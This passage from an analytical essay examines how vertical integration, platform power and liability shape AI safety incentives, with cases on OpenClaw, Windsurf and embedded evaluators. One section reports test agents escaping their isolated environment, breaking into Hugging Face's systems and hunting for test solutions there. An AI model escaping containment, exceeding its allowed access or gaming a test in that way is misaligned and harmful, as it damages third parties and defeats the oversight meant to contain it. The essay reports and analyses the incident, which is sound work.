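But a merger doesn't make the combined firm count strangers' losses. In the furniture shop example, a safeguard costs $100,000 a year and saves the shop $40,000 and strangers $400,000. Suppose the model maker would also lose $30,000 in business without the safeguard. Neither firm would pay for it alone. A merged firm would save $70,000, which is still less than the safeguard costs. Integration changes the decision only when the safeguard would prevent combined losses to the two firms that exceed its cost.

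Buying up deployers can even weaken the incentive to invest in safety. In Tsoy's theory, competing deployers invest in safety partly to win customers from each other. That rivalry would continue if a model maker bought one deployer, but it would end if the model maker bought all of them.

### Finding and fixing faults

A single owner can read the records from every layer, test how the parts work together, and fix a problem wherever the repair is cheapest. It also avoids what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a specialist spends $1 million on a filter that works with only one company's model. Once the money is spent, that company can demand a much lower price, because nobody else can use the filter. A specialist who expects this won't build it. A model maker that builds the filter itself doesn't face this risk.

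These advantages depend on how the company is run. The research, security and product teams of a large firm may know as little about each other's work as separate companies do. The executives who decide when to fix a fault also decide when to release the product, and they can overrule a product team that wants to wait. An independent customer, such as a bank that tests a model before buying it, is harder to overrule because it has its own money at stake and can go to another supplier.

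Few vertical firms have given up outside customers altogether. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell their models to other businesses, so their models still get some independent inspection. But those customers can test only what the developer offers them, and that excludes most of the models it uses internally.

### What the marginal buyer will pay for

An integrated firm doesn't have to share the return on safety with a supplier, but it still has to earn that return from its customers. Michael Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, showed why a firm with market power may earn too little of it.

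Let P(x, q) be the highest price at which a firm can sell x units of a product with safety level q. That price is set by the marginal buyer, the one who would be the first to leave if it rose. Now let the firm improve safety slightly and keep selling x units. It can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to the marginal buyer, written P_q(x, q). Its revenue therefore rises by

x · P_q(x, q).

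The benefit to all the buyers together is the sum of what the improvement is worth to each of them:

∫₀ˣ P_q(v, q) dv.

The firm compares the cost of the improvement with the first expression, while a planner who cared about buyers and the firm alike would compare it with the integral. For a given level of sales, the firm provides too little safety if the average buyer values it more than the marginal buyer does.

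Suppose 100 businesses each value an AI assistant at $300 a year and pay that price. A safeguard would cost the seller $2,000 a year and be worth $4,200 a year to the customers, $50 to each of 80 and $10 to each of the other 20. If the seller raises the price by $10, it keeps every customer but collects only $1,000 more. If it raises the price by $50, it collects $4,000 more from the 80 but loses the $6,000 the other 20 were paying. Neither increase covers the cost of the safeguard, so the seller leaves it out.

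The seller could avoid this problem by offering the safeguard as a $50 option, but only if the precaution can be separated from the rest of the product. If the most hesitant customers are also the most worried about safety, the firm instead has a reason to provide more safety than the average buyer wants. Spence's argument is about market power, so it applies equally to a dominant component seller. It counts against vertical integration to the extent that owning more layers gives a firm more power over its customers.

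### Shutting others out

Foreclosure means using control of one layer to shut rivals out of another. An integrated firm might refuse to rent chips to a competing model maker or keep a competing assistant off its phones. High prices or long delays could have much the same effect.

A refusal also costs the firm some sales. Suppose it earns u from its supplies for each customer the rival serves, and d from each customer of its own product. If a share s of the rival's customers would switch to the firm's product, refusing pays when

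s × d > u.

If the firm's upstream margin u is $10 per customer and its downstream margin d is $30, refusing to supply the rival is profitable when more than a third of the rival's customers would switch to the firm. Few will switch if the rival can easily find another supplier, so foreclosure is most tempting when the input is scarce.

A firm that owns the whole stack could harm safety by excluding firms that check or improve AI products. An auditor needs access to models and enough computing power to test them. A company that sells safety filters needs to connect them to other firms' models and users, and platform owners can make this difficult by restricting rival tools. Developers already choose who sees their models first. *Concentrating Intelligence* notes that OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to companies including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, which put them ahead of their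 competitors. A developer could favour friendly testers in the same way.

But foreclosure might slow the race. In Gan's main model, each lab has less reason to hurry when there are fewer labs. There might, however, be fewer outsiders able to tell whether the remaining labs were using the time well. *Concentrating Intelligence* accepts that safety would have to take priority over competition if AI came to pose serious safety risks.

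Firms can also tie layers together by contract. A staff report from the FTC (2025), the American competition and consumer protection agency, examined partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies got rights to equity or a share of revenue, along with some rights to be consulted, exercise control or receive exclusive treatment. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, affect other firms' access to computing power and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers.

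A cloud company with these rights could insist on more safety testing, but it could just as easily press for an earlier release, especially if its own products depend on the model.

Some of the ties have since loosened. In 2024, *Concentrating Intelligence* warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and a developer of competing models, could use its position to "strangle" OpenAI. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had more than one main supplier, which limits what any single supplier can demand. But both still depend on a small group of companies, some of which compete with them.

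### Google's other businesses

Google is the fullest example of a vertical strategy because it owns every layer from chips to distribution. It also has unusual access to data. *Concentrating Intelligence* reports that Google has trained models on material from its public platforms, including YouTube, and that data-rich companies have restricted what other developers' web crawlers can collect.

Google rents chips and data-centre capacity to Anthropic, even though Anthropic competes with Gemini. One possible reason is that foreclosure would be unprofitable. If Google refused to supply Anthropic, Anthropic could move much of its work to Amazon, and Google would lose the rent without gaining many Gemini users.

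Google's large advertising income should let it release new products later than a start-up that needs revenue, and for a while it did wait. Its researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and by 2021 it had a conversational model, LaMDA, but gave the public little access to it. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

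A simple calculation shows how the same income can first reduce release pressure and then increase it. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year from search. A chatbot would bring in $5 billion but take $8 billion from search, so releasing it would lose $3 billion. The company waits. If a competitor then releases a similar chatbot, search loses the $8 billion anyway, and the company gains $5 billion by releasing its own. It gains even more if its chatbot keeps users who would otherwise leave for good. (The numbers are invented.)

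Google may also have held LaMDA back because its answers were unreliable or expensive to produce, so the timing doesn't prove that search income was the reason. Google's later conduct also gives little sign that a secure income makes a developer more careful. It published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late and received a slightly lower safety grade than OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which has a comparable older business. Most plausibly, search income eased the pressure to release models until a rival threatened search itself.

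### The break-in at Hugging Face

The arguments so far concern products that a firm sells, but harm can also occur before any sale. During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused serious harm to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards to show the models' full abilities, and it relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began to get around that isolation on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They were trying to complete the test, and OpenAI (2026) says they looked for the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6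 Sol, a released model, was also involved.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July, and made its role public on 21 July.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, an alert led its responders to unexpected activity by agents in the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut that service down and added restrictions, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before the agents got out. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

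This fits poorly with the claim that an integrated firm sees faults at every layer. OpenAI controlled the models, the software that made them agents and the environment in which they ran. It had the relevant alerts, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents' activity meant.

Much of the immediate burden fell on Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding the affected machines, replacing credentials, bringing in outside specialists and reporting the attack to the police. The commercial AI models it first tried to use for the investigation blocked its requests because their filters could not distinguish a victim's analysis from an attacker's. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2,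 an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers.

The episode shows why a defender may need a supplier that can't cut it off, although the filters were a safety measure and had nothing to do with foreclosure. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed an alliance that month to develop open-source tools for cyber defence. He also notes the opposing worry that users can sometimes strip the safeguards from open-weight models, which could eventually let anyone carry out similar attacks.

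OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or on its products, but it withdrew the prototype from research use, hired outside advisers, and introduced stricter controls that slowed its research. It also helped Hugging Face investigate and gave it access to OpenAI's models for cyber defence.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked OpenAI for a full public record of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for building defences. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. Four days later, Delangue spoke of "good conversations" with OpenAI. Novak (2026) reported in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* that it was still unclear whether OpenAI would ever provide the computing power, and suggested that Delangue thought his company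 was too small to fight a leading developer in court.

*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a September lawsuit to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents' conduct. OpenAI says the case has no merit. California filed its own suit in November. If such cases succeed, they could move some of the cost of future incidents back to the developer.

A firm that only sold components could have caused the same damage, since any model maker may run tests like these. The incident is therefore weak evidence on whether vertical firms are safer than component sellers. But it does show that paying customers' interests may not protect anyone from a developer's internal use of its models. According to OpenAI, the guardrails on its public products would have classified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Those guardrails were not operating in the test.

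### Evaluators inside the developer

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the conclusion is hard to dispute, because a customer who inspected every product OpenAI sold would never have seen the prototype.

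Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer and can examine its internal models, records and procedures. They could replace some of the scrutiny a firm loses when it becomes its own customer, and they could also examine models it doesn't sell. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

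Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian-language report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

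METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research shows how much redaction can matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

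METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives readers its conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. It explains that Anthropic was entitled to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This right to redact was broader than the one Anthropic described in October, perhaps because the assessment began in August.

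Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable in a race, and sharing the information might well have increased the danger. But it also means that competition limits what an outside evaluator can prove to the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had far less of this problem. The companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

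The published estimate still helps rivals decide whether to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back together only if they learn of each other's progress soon enough. They need to know how fast a competitor is moving, but not what methods it uses.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training and internal use, as well as in tests. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded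 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested. Mowshowitz (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. Apollo's project does at least cover the stage of development where the Hugging Face incident occurred.

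Some critics doubt that even Anthropic's version is a real check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that they are too close socially to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess, but that rule does not address social ties.

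The objection about authority is the most serious. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, which suggests that METR can be candid despite those ties. But a large customer that dislikes what it finds can switch suppliers, while an evaluator can only publish and hope that customers, investors or governments respond. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Neither company has said that an evaluator could stop a test or delay a release.

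## When one firm runs the platform others build on

A platform owner has much more power over the firms that build on its platform than an outside evaluator has over a developer, because the owner can change their terms or cut them off. It can use that power against dangerous tools or against competitors, and can do so most easily when users and builders would find it hard to leave.

### What could make one platform win

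A platform has a network effect when each new participant makes it more useful to the others. Users choose an AI assistant partly for the tools that work with it, and builders make tools for the assistants that have users. Suppose a builder spends $50,000 adapting a tool to an assistant and earns $1 from each user. It will ignore any assistant that can offer fewer than 50,000 users, and that assistant will struggle to grow without tools. If a shared protocol cuts the cost to $5,000, an assistant with 5,000 users is worth supporting too. (The numbers are invented.)

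Such protocols already exist. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. Some harnesses also work with several models. OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, supports models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and has more than 50 integrations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). OpenClaw's users keep the same tools when they change models, which weakens the network effect for each model maker, though it may create one for OpenClaw.

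Stored memory and workflows can also keep customers from switching. An assistant may have learned a user's projects and habits over a year, and a business may have spent months adjusting its instructions to one model. If starting again would cost a customer $300, the platform owner can charge up to $300 more than an equally good competitor before the customer leaves. It could instead let quality, including safety, fall by an amount worth up to $300 to the customer.

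For some users, the technical part of switching is now easy. Anthropic offers a tool for importing memories into Claude, and Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) explains how to change the model used by the OpenClaw agent by editing one entry in a settings file. The agent may not work as well afterwards, because its creator built it around Claude.

Shared protocols weaken default placement less than they weaken a platform's other advantages. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. ChatGPT became popular without a similar deal, so a good enough chatbot can succeed without one. That may be harder for an agent, because it needs permission to read messages and operate other apps, and the owner of the phone's operating system controls those permissions.

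This evidence doesn't suggest that one model maker is about to become the only platform. Some agents and the large clouds already offer a choice of competing models, though being able to switch is weaker evidence of competition than actual switching. The companies that control phones and operating systems look better protected from competition than the model makers do.

### Why an owner would police quality

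A platform owner has a commercial reason to care about what others build, because good products built on the platform make it more valuable and let the owner charge more for it. Farrell and Weiser (2002) call this argument "internalizing complementary efficiencies" in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*.

In their example of a game console, the selection of games is worth $100 to each console buyer if independent studios compete to supply it. If the console's maker shuts the studios out, the selection is worth only $70, and the maker has to cut the console's price by $30 or sell fewer consoles. Shutting out the studios therefore pays only if the maker earns more than $30 per buyer from its own games.

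The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose unsafe tools make an AI assistant worth $10 a year less to each user, and the owner could screen them out for $4 per user. It would, because it could then charge $10 more. Screening is especially useful when users can't judge the tools themselves. Farrell and Weiser note that free entry can then spoil the market for all suppliers, including good ones.

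However, an owner can charge only for safety that its customers value. As in Spence's theory of quality, the marginal buyer determines how much the price can rise. If the $10 loss falls on strangers instead of users, the owner gets nothing for preventing it and saves the $4 by not doing so.

Farrell and Weiser also describe eight exceptions, in which an owner may shut out products that would improve its platform. They had telephone networks, cable television and Microsoft Windows in mind, so the last column of the table is an inference.

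| Exception | Why the owner may shut out good products | How well it fits AI |
|---|---|---|
| Price regulation | It can't charge more for the platform, so it seeks profit in the products built on it | Poorly, since developers set their own prices, though the owner of a free assistant has a similar motive |
| Price discrimination | Controlling the add-ons helps it charge some customers more | Well, because an owner can bill agents separately from chats |
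| Potential competition | An add-on may help a rival platform to enter | Well, because a harness that supports many models makes each one easier to replace |
| Bargaining problems | The two sides fail to agree, or builders stop investing because they expect the owner to take the gains | Plausibly, for small builders whose features the owner can copy |
| Incompetent management | Managers protect an in-house product that earns less than outside ones would bring in | Plausibly, where a model maker has its own harness team |
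| Option value | It fears that it could not close the platform again | Plausibly, for new permissions whose dangers are still unclear |
| Regulatory strategy | Opening one part may lead regulators to demand access to others | Uncertain, because it depends on future access rules |
| Incomplete complementarity | Add-ons also sell without the platform, and shutting them out denies them the scale to compete elsewhere | Well, because a harness that loses Claude's users has fewer customers to support its work with other models |

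Potential competition is probably the most important exception for AI. Farrell and Weiser illustrate it with Microsoft's campaign against the Netscape browser in the 1990s. Netscape made Windows more useful, but developers could also write programs for the browser instead of for Windows, which might eventually have made Windows easier to replace. A harness like OpenClaw puts a model maker in a position similar to Microsoft's.

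The option to close part of a platform again after opening it matters for safety as well as profit. Suppose an owner earns $10 per user by keeping that part closed, while opening it would bring in either $5 or $12, with equal probability. If the owner can close it again after a disappointing trial, opening is worth $11 on average, ignoring any loss during the trial. If opening is permanent, it is worth only $8.50 on average, so the owner keeps that part closed. A law that punished owners for closing access would also discourage them from testing a risky permission with outside builders, since they might need to withdraw it.

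Farrell and Weiser saw no comparable list of reasons why an owner would open its platform too much. But one reason is that a harmful builder's fees are worth as much to the owner as anyone else's, while the harm falls on others. Spier and Van Loo (2024) argue that lawmakers and judges have neglected platforms' "financial incentives to allow bad actors" and the automated monitoring that now makes it feasible to catch them.

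### Making the platform pay for harm

In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2024) ask when liability would make a platform screen more carefully. In their model, the platform charges builders a fee for each interaction with a user. Some builders are harmful and the rest are safe, but the platform can't tell them apart without checking. It can keep the harmful ones out either by raising the fee until they leave or by paying to find and block them.

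Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fifth of builders are harmful. An interaction is worth $64 to a harmful builder and $50 to a safe one. It has an 80% chance of causing $100 of damage if the builder is harmful and a 10% chance if the builder is safe. An interaction with a harmful builder therefore does $80 of damage on average against a gain of $64, so society loses $16.

If builders have no money to pay damages, a higher fee drives out the safe builders first, because access is worth less to them. The platform therefore charges $50 and attracts both safe and harmful builders. If the platform isn't liable, it earns $50 from each harmful builder and has no reason to look for them.

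Making the platform pay a small part of the damages changes nothing. The platform expects to pay 80% of its share for each harmful builder, so such a builder stays profitable for it until the share passes $62.50 of every $100 in damages. At full liability, the platform loses $30 on each harmful builder, while society loses only $16, because the platform ignores the $14 the builder keeps after paying the fee. It therefore spends too much on checking.

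The best level of platform liability lies in between. Let d be the damage, w the amount that a builder can pay, and θ_b and θ_g the probabilities of damage from harmful and safe builders. Let ŵ be the level of builder liability at which access is worth the same to both kinds. It equals the difference in their gains divided by the difference in their probabilities, here 14/0.7, or $20. When w is at most ŵ, the platform should pay

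d − w − (1 − θ_g/θ_b)(ŵ − w).

With w at zero, this comes to $82.50. The platform then loses exactly $16 on each harmful builder and checks as much as society would want.

The access fee can drive out harmful builders once builders can pay more than $20 of every $100 in damages. If they pay $25, a harmful builder will pay up to $44 for access and a safe one up to $47.50. A fee of $47.50 would exclude the harmful builders, but only the remaining four-fifths would pay it, for an average of $38 across all builders. A platform without liability therefore charges $44 and keeps everyone. It switches to $47.50 when it must itself pay more than $37.50 of every $100 in damages. If builders pay more than about $33 of every $100, the platform charges a fee that only safe builders will pay, even without liability.

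Liability is less useful when users choose each product themselves, can see how carefully the platform checks it, and take all the harm into account. Dangerous products then reduce what users will pay, so the platform loses money on them even without liability. These conditions seldom all hold for AI platforms. A furniture shop that adds a payment tool to its agent can't easily see how the platform vetted the tool, and strangers who receive a false payment link had no say in choosing it.

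Competition between platforms can replace liability. In an extension with two platforms, Hua and Spier find that liability is unnecessary if users see the platforms as close substitutes and a higher fee is enough to deter harmful builders. The safer platform then wins users. Liability becomes necessary again when the platforms are less alike. Stored memory and default placement presumably have the same effect as differences between platforms, so the case for liability is stronger where customers find it hard to switch.

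The model is not specific to AI, and its division of builders into harmful and safe fits AI tools imperfectly. A tool that sends emails may be harmless in one agent and dangerous in another that also reads messages from strangers. A platform that only checks tools before admitting them will miss that kind of harm.

### OpenClaw and the flat-rate subscription

Anthropic sells Claude in two main ways. Developers pay by the token through its API, an interface for other programs, and subscribers pay a flat monthly price of up to $200. When the subscription also worked in outside harnesses, Anthropic was, intentionally or not, running a platform for those harnesses.

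The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under an earlier name. Users can send it instructions through WhatsApp or Telegram, and many connected it to a Claude subscription and left it running all day. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), a Chinese-language report, describes how Anthropic blocked several outside tools in early 2026 and restricted subscription sign-in to its own products in mid-February.

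On Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's own coding harness, Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover outside harnesses. The change applied first to OpenClaw, and Anthropic said it would extend it to the others within weeks. The Next Web dates the change to 4 April, while The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) gives 5 April.

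Users could still run Claude in OpenClaw by paying API prices or buying "extra usage" on top of their subscription. Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee, discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance, and refunds on request. The subscription still covered Claude Code.

Cherny gave capacity as the reason, writing, "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." According to The Next Web, an OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at API prices. At $1,000 a day, a month would cost $30,000, or 150 times the price of the most expensive subscription. The same article reports that heavy users' usage would have cost more than five times what they paid if billed at API prices, so the daily figure probably describes extreme cases. API prices presumably include a profit margin, so both figures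 overstate what the agents cost Anthropic.

Capacity is a good reason to limit heavy use, but it doesn't explain why the limit should depend on whose harness a customer uses. Anthropic already capped usage during busy periods, as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* notes, and a tighter cap would have applied to heavy users of Claude Code as well. Part of the explanation is that OpenClaw seems to have wasted computing power. Cherny himself contributed changes to its next release that made better use of caching, which saves a model from processing the same text again. Anthropic could therefore have set an efficiency standard for outside harnesses instead of excluding them.

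Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed harness and then locking out open source. He had joined OpenAI in February, so he had an interest in the dispute. Anthropic's first blocks seem to have come before he joined and affected other tools too, so retaliation against OpenAI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It is more plausible that Anthropic was favoring Claude Code. That explanation fits Farrell and Weiser's exception for potential competition, because OpenClaw's users can take their agents to another model.

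Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI employee, hinted online that the company would support the users Anthropic had turned away, and by May OpenAI was courting them for its coding agent, Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). An interview in Scientific American attributes OpenAI's more generous limits to its larger supply of computing power. *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, observes that platforms may use openness to set themselves apart from competitors. If OpenAI was doing this, its more generous limits may last only while it has computing power to spare.

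Suppliers of open-weight models also benefited. Hugging Face had published its switching guide on 27 March in response to Anthropic's earlier limits. The guide recommended GLM-5, a Chinese model, through Hugging Face's hosting service, or a smaller Qwen model for users with 32 gigabytes of memory. Anthropic can no longer monitor users who switch to a model on their own computers, so restricting access can reduce oversight of their agents.

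Anthropic then changed its policy more than once. In May it announced that, from 15 June, subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside tools. The credit would range from $20 to $200, according to Zed, which makes a code editor affected by the plan. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic paused the change on 15 June, about two hours after announcing that it had begun.

The rule that applied afterwards is unclear. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) states in its June update that third-party apps still drew on subscription limits. But Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a personal blog post from July, quotes a notice in another harness warning that Anthropic charged for such use by the token. In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to some of its plans. When terms change this often, a builder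 can hardly plan a product around them, let alone pay to test it carefully.

### Windsurf and the supplier that competes with its customer

A year earlier, Anthropic had restricted a paying business customer, Windsurf, whose coding tool offered Claude alongside other models and competed with Claude Code. In early June 2025, days after reports that OpenAI would buy the company for about $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

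The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Windsurf had less than a week's notice of the cut. Windsurf had some capacity through other providers, but not enough, and its users could connect their own Anthropic accounts. It also lowered its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anthropic again cited limited computing power, but Kaplan, its chief science officer, confirmed that the takeover reports had largely prompted the decision to cut Windsurf's access. He said it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said his company had wanted to pay for all the capacity it used, The American Bazaar reported. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

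Refusing to supply a competitor is an ordinary commercial decision, and Kaplan was open about it. Such refusals may still affect safety, because independent customers are among the few outsiders who test a model seriously. A customer that could lose access within a week has a reason to keep quiet about the faults it finds, especially if its supplier sells a rival product. This is an inference, and Windsurf did not report this pressure.

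### Telling a safety rule from a commercial one

Anthropic didn't defend either decision as a safety measure. But a platform owner that wanted to exclude a competitor could easily cite safety as the reason, because outsiders rarely have the information to check. They can judge such a claim better by looking at whether the rule also binds the owner's own products, whether the owner has documented the risk, and whether a narrower rule would work.

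If a platform owner exempts its own products from a rule, that is a warning sign but not proof that the rule's stated purpose is a pretext. The owner may be able to monitor its own harness and stop it quickly, which it can't do with someone else's. In that case, it should be willing to admit outside harnesses that offer equivalent controls. Equal treatment doesn't prove good faith either, because a rule that applies to everyone can still hurt a competitor badly and hurt the owner very little.

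Documentation is more convincing when it describes actual incidents or tests that others can repeat. For example, the new section on deceptive campaigns in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) follows a threat report about state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The evidence still comes from the company that wrote the rule, but it is specific enough for others to investigate.

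A rule is also more suspicious if it forbids much more than the risk requires. If outside tools might leak customers' passwords, for example, the platform owner could stop those tools from storing passwords without banning them entirely.

Anthropic currently restricts code-breaking on security grounds. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announces restrictions meant to prevent "new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography". Cryptography protects bank payments and private messages, so a new attack could harm millions of people who have never used Claude.

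The rule does fairly well on equal treatment. Anthropic's usage policy covers both Claude Code and outside products, so customers can't escape the restriction by moving to Anthropic's harness. If Anthropic exempted Claude Security, one of its own products, that would be a reason to doubt the rule's fairness. The policy also doesn't govern Anthropic's own researchers, which matters because the break-in at Hugging Face began with a developer's internal tests.

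The possible harm is obvious, but its likelihood is harder to judge. The most useful evidence would be a test of how much Claude improves an attacker's chances against systems in real use. Anthropic could let an outside evaluator confirm the result without publishing the method.

The rule's stated aim is also fairly narrow, because it concerns new attacks on widely used systems and not cryptography in general. But cryptographers look for such attacks so that weak systems can be replaced before criminals exploit them. Anthropic could limit the rule's effect on this work by giving vetted researchers access, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking abilities. Overall, the rule looks like a real safety measure, because it means turning away paying work and gives customers no reason to prefer Anthropic's other products.

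Anthropic's sign-in rule would be harder to defend on security grounds. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page reserves subscription sign-in for ordinary use of Claude Code and other Anthropic applications. Outside developers may not offer it in their own products or send requests through a customer's subscription. The page also forbids them to collect or store customers' sign-in credentials. That narrower ban is sensible and would address credential theft on its own, while still letting customers use their subscriptions elsewhere. The page gives no security reason for the wider restriction, which makes more sense as a way to control costs and keep customers in Anthropic's own products.

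## Which customers pay for safety

A developer's strategy also affects who its customers are. A firm that sells models as components deals mostly with other businesses, while one that owns a popular app or phone deals mostly with the public. Customers lose different things when an AI system fails, and some can check a product far better than others, so they differ in how much safety they will pay for.

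Gertz and Kilcrease divide the demand for AI into four markets: enterprises, consumers, governments and the developer's own use. They draw on published material and dozens of confidential interviews to describe likely incentives, and do not claim to show cause and effect.

### Four kinds of buyer

Gertz and Kilcrease expect enterprises to demand more safety than consumers do, especially in heavily regulated industries. An enterprise suffers much of the harm when an AI system fails inside its own operations. If an electricity company's agent causes a power cut, the company faces angry customers, regulators and possibly lawsuits. Its IT and security staff can watch the agent and notice odd behaviour, but they can't easily see how the developer trained the model or how useful it would be to a criminal elsewhere. The company also loses little if that criminal succeeds.

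Consumers suffer directly from bad advice or leaked personal data, but they can seldom judge these risks in advance. Gertz and Kilcrease point out that people have shown little interest in how earlier online services used their data. Consumers may also worry much more about a break-in to their own account than about the same chatbot helping a stranger attack a hospital. Developers funded by advertising earn more when people use a product for longer, which isn't always good for the user. Courts are now hearing cases about people who killed themselves or others after intensive conversations with chatbots. If the plaintiffs win, developers will bear more of the financial cost of such harm.

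Governments have the broadest reason to care about safety, because they have to deal with a disaster whoever causes it. Military buyers in particular want systems that behave predictably, and a large agency can ask for test results that a developer would never publish. But a government may also want to use AI against people, for example for surveillance, and may press a developer to remove guardrails that protect them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about such guardrails.

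When a developer uses its own model to write code, choose advertisements or trade shares, no outside buyer inspects the model. The developer can see everything, but it may skip safeguards because it never expects to release the model. Gertz and Kilcrease imagine a biotech company that automates its research in secret and accidentally creates a dangerous pathogen. Keeping a model in-house limits the number of people who could misuse it, but the break-in at Hugging Face showed that outsiders can still be harmed.

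### How the markets fit the strategies

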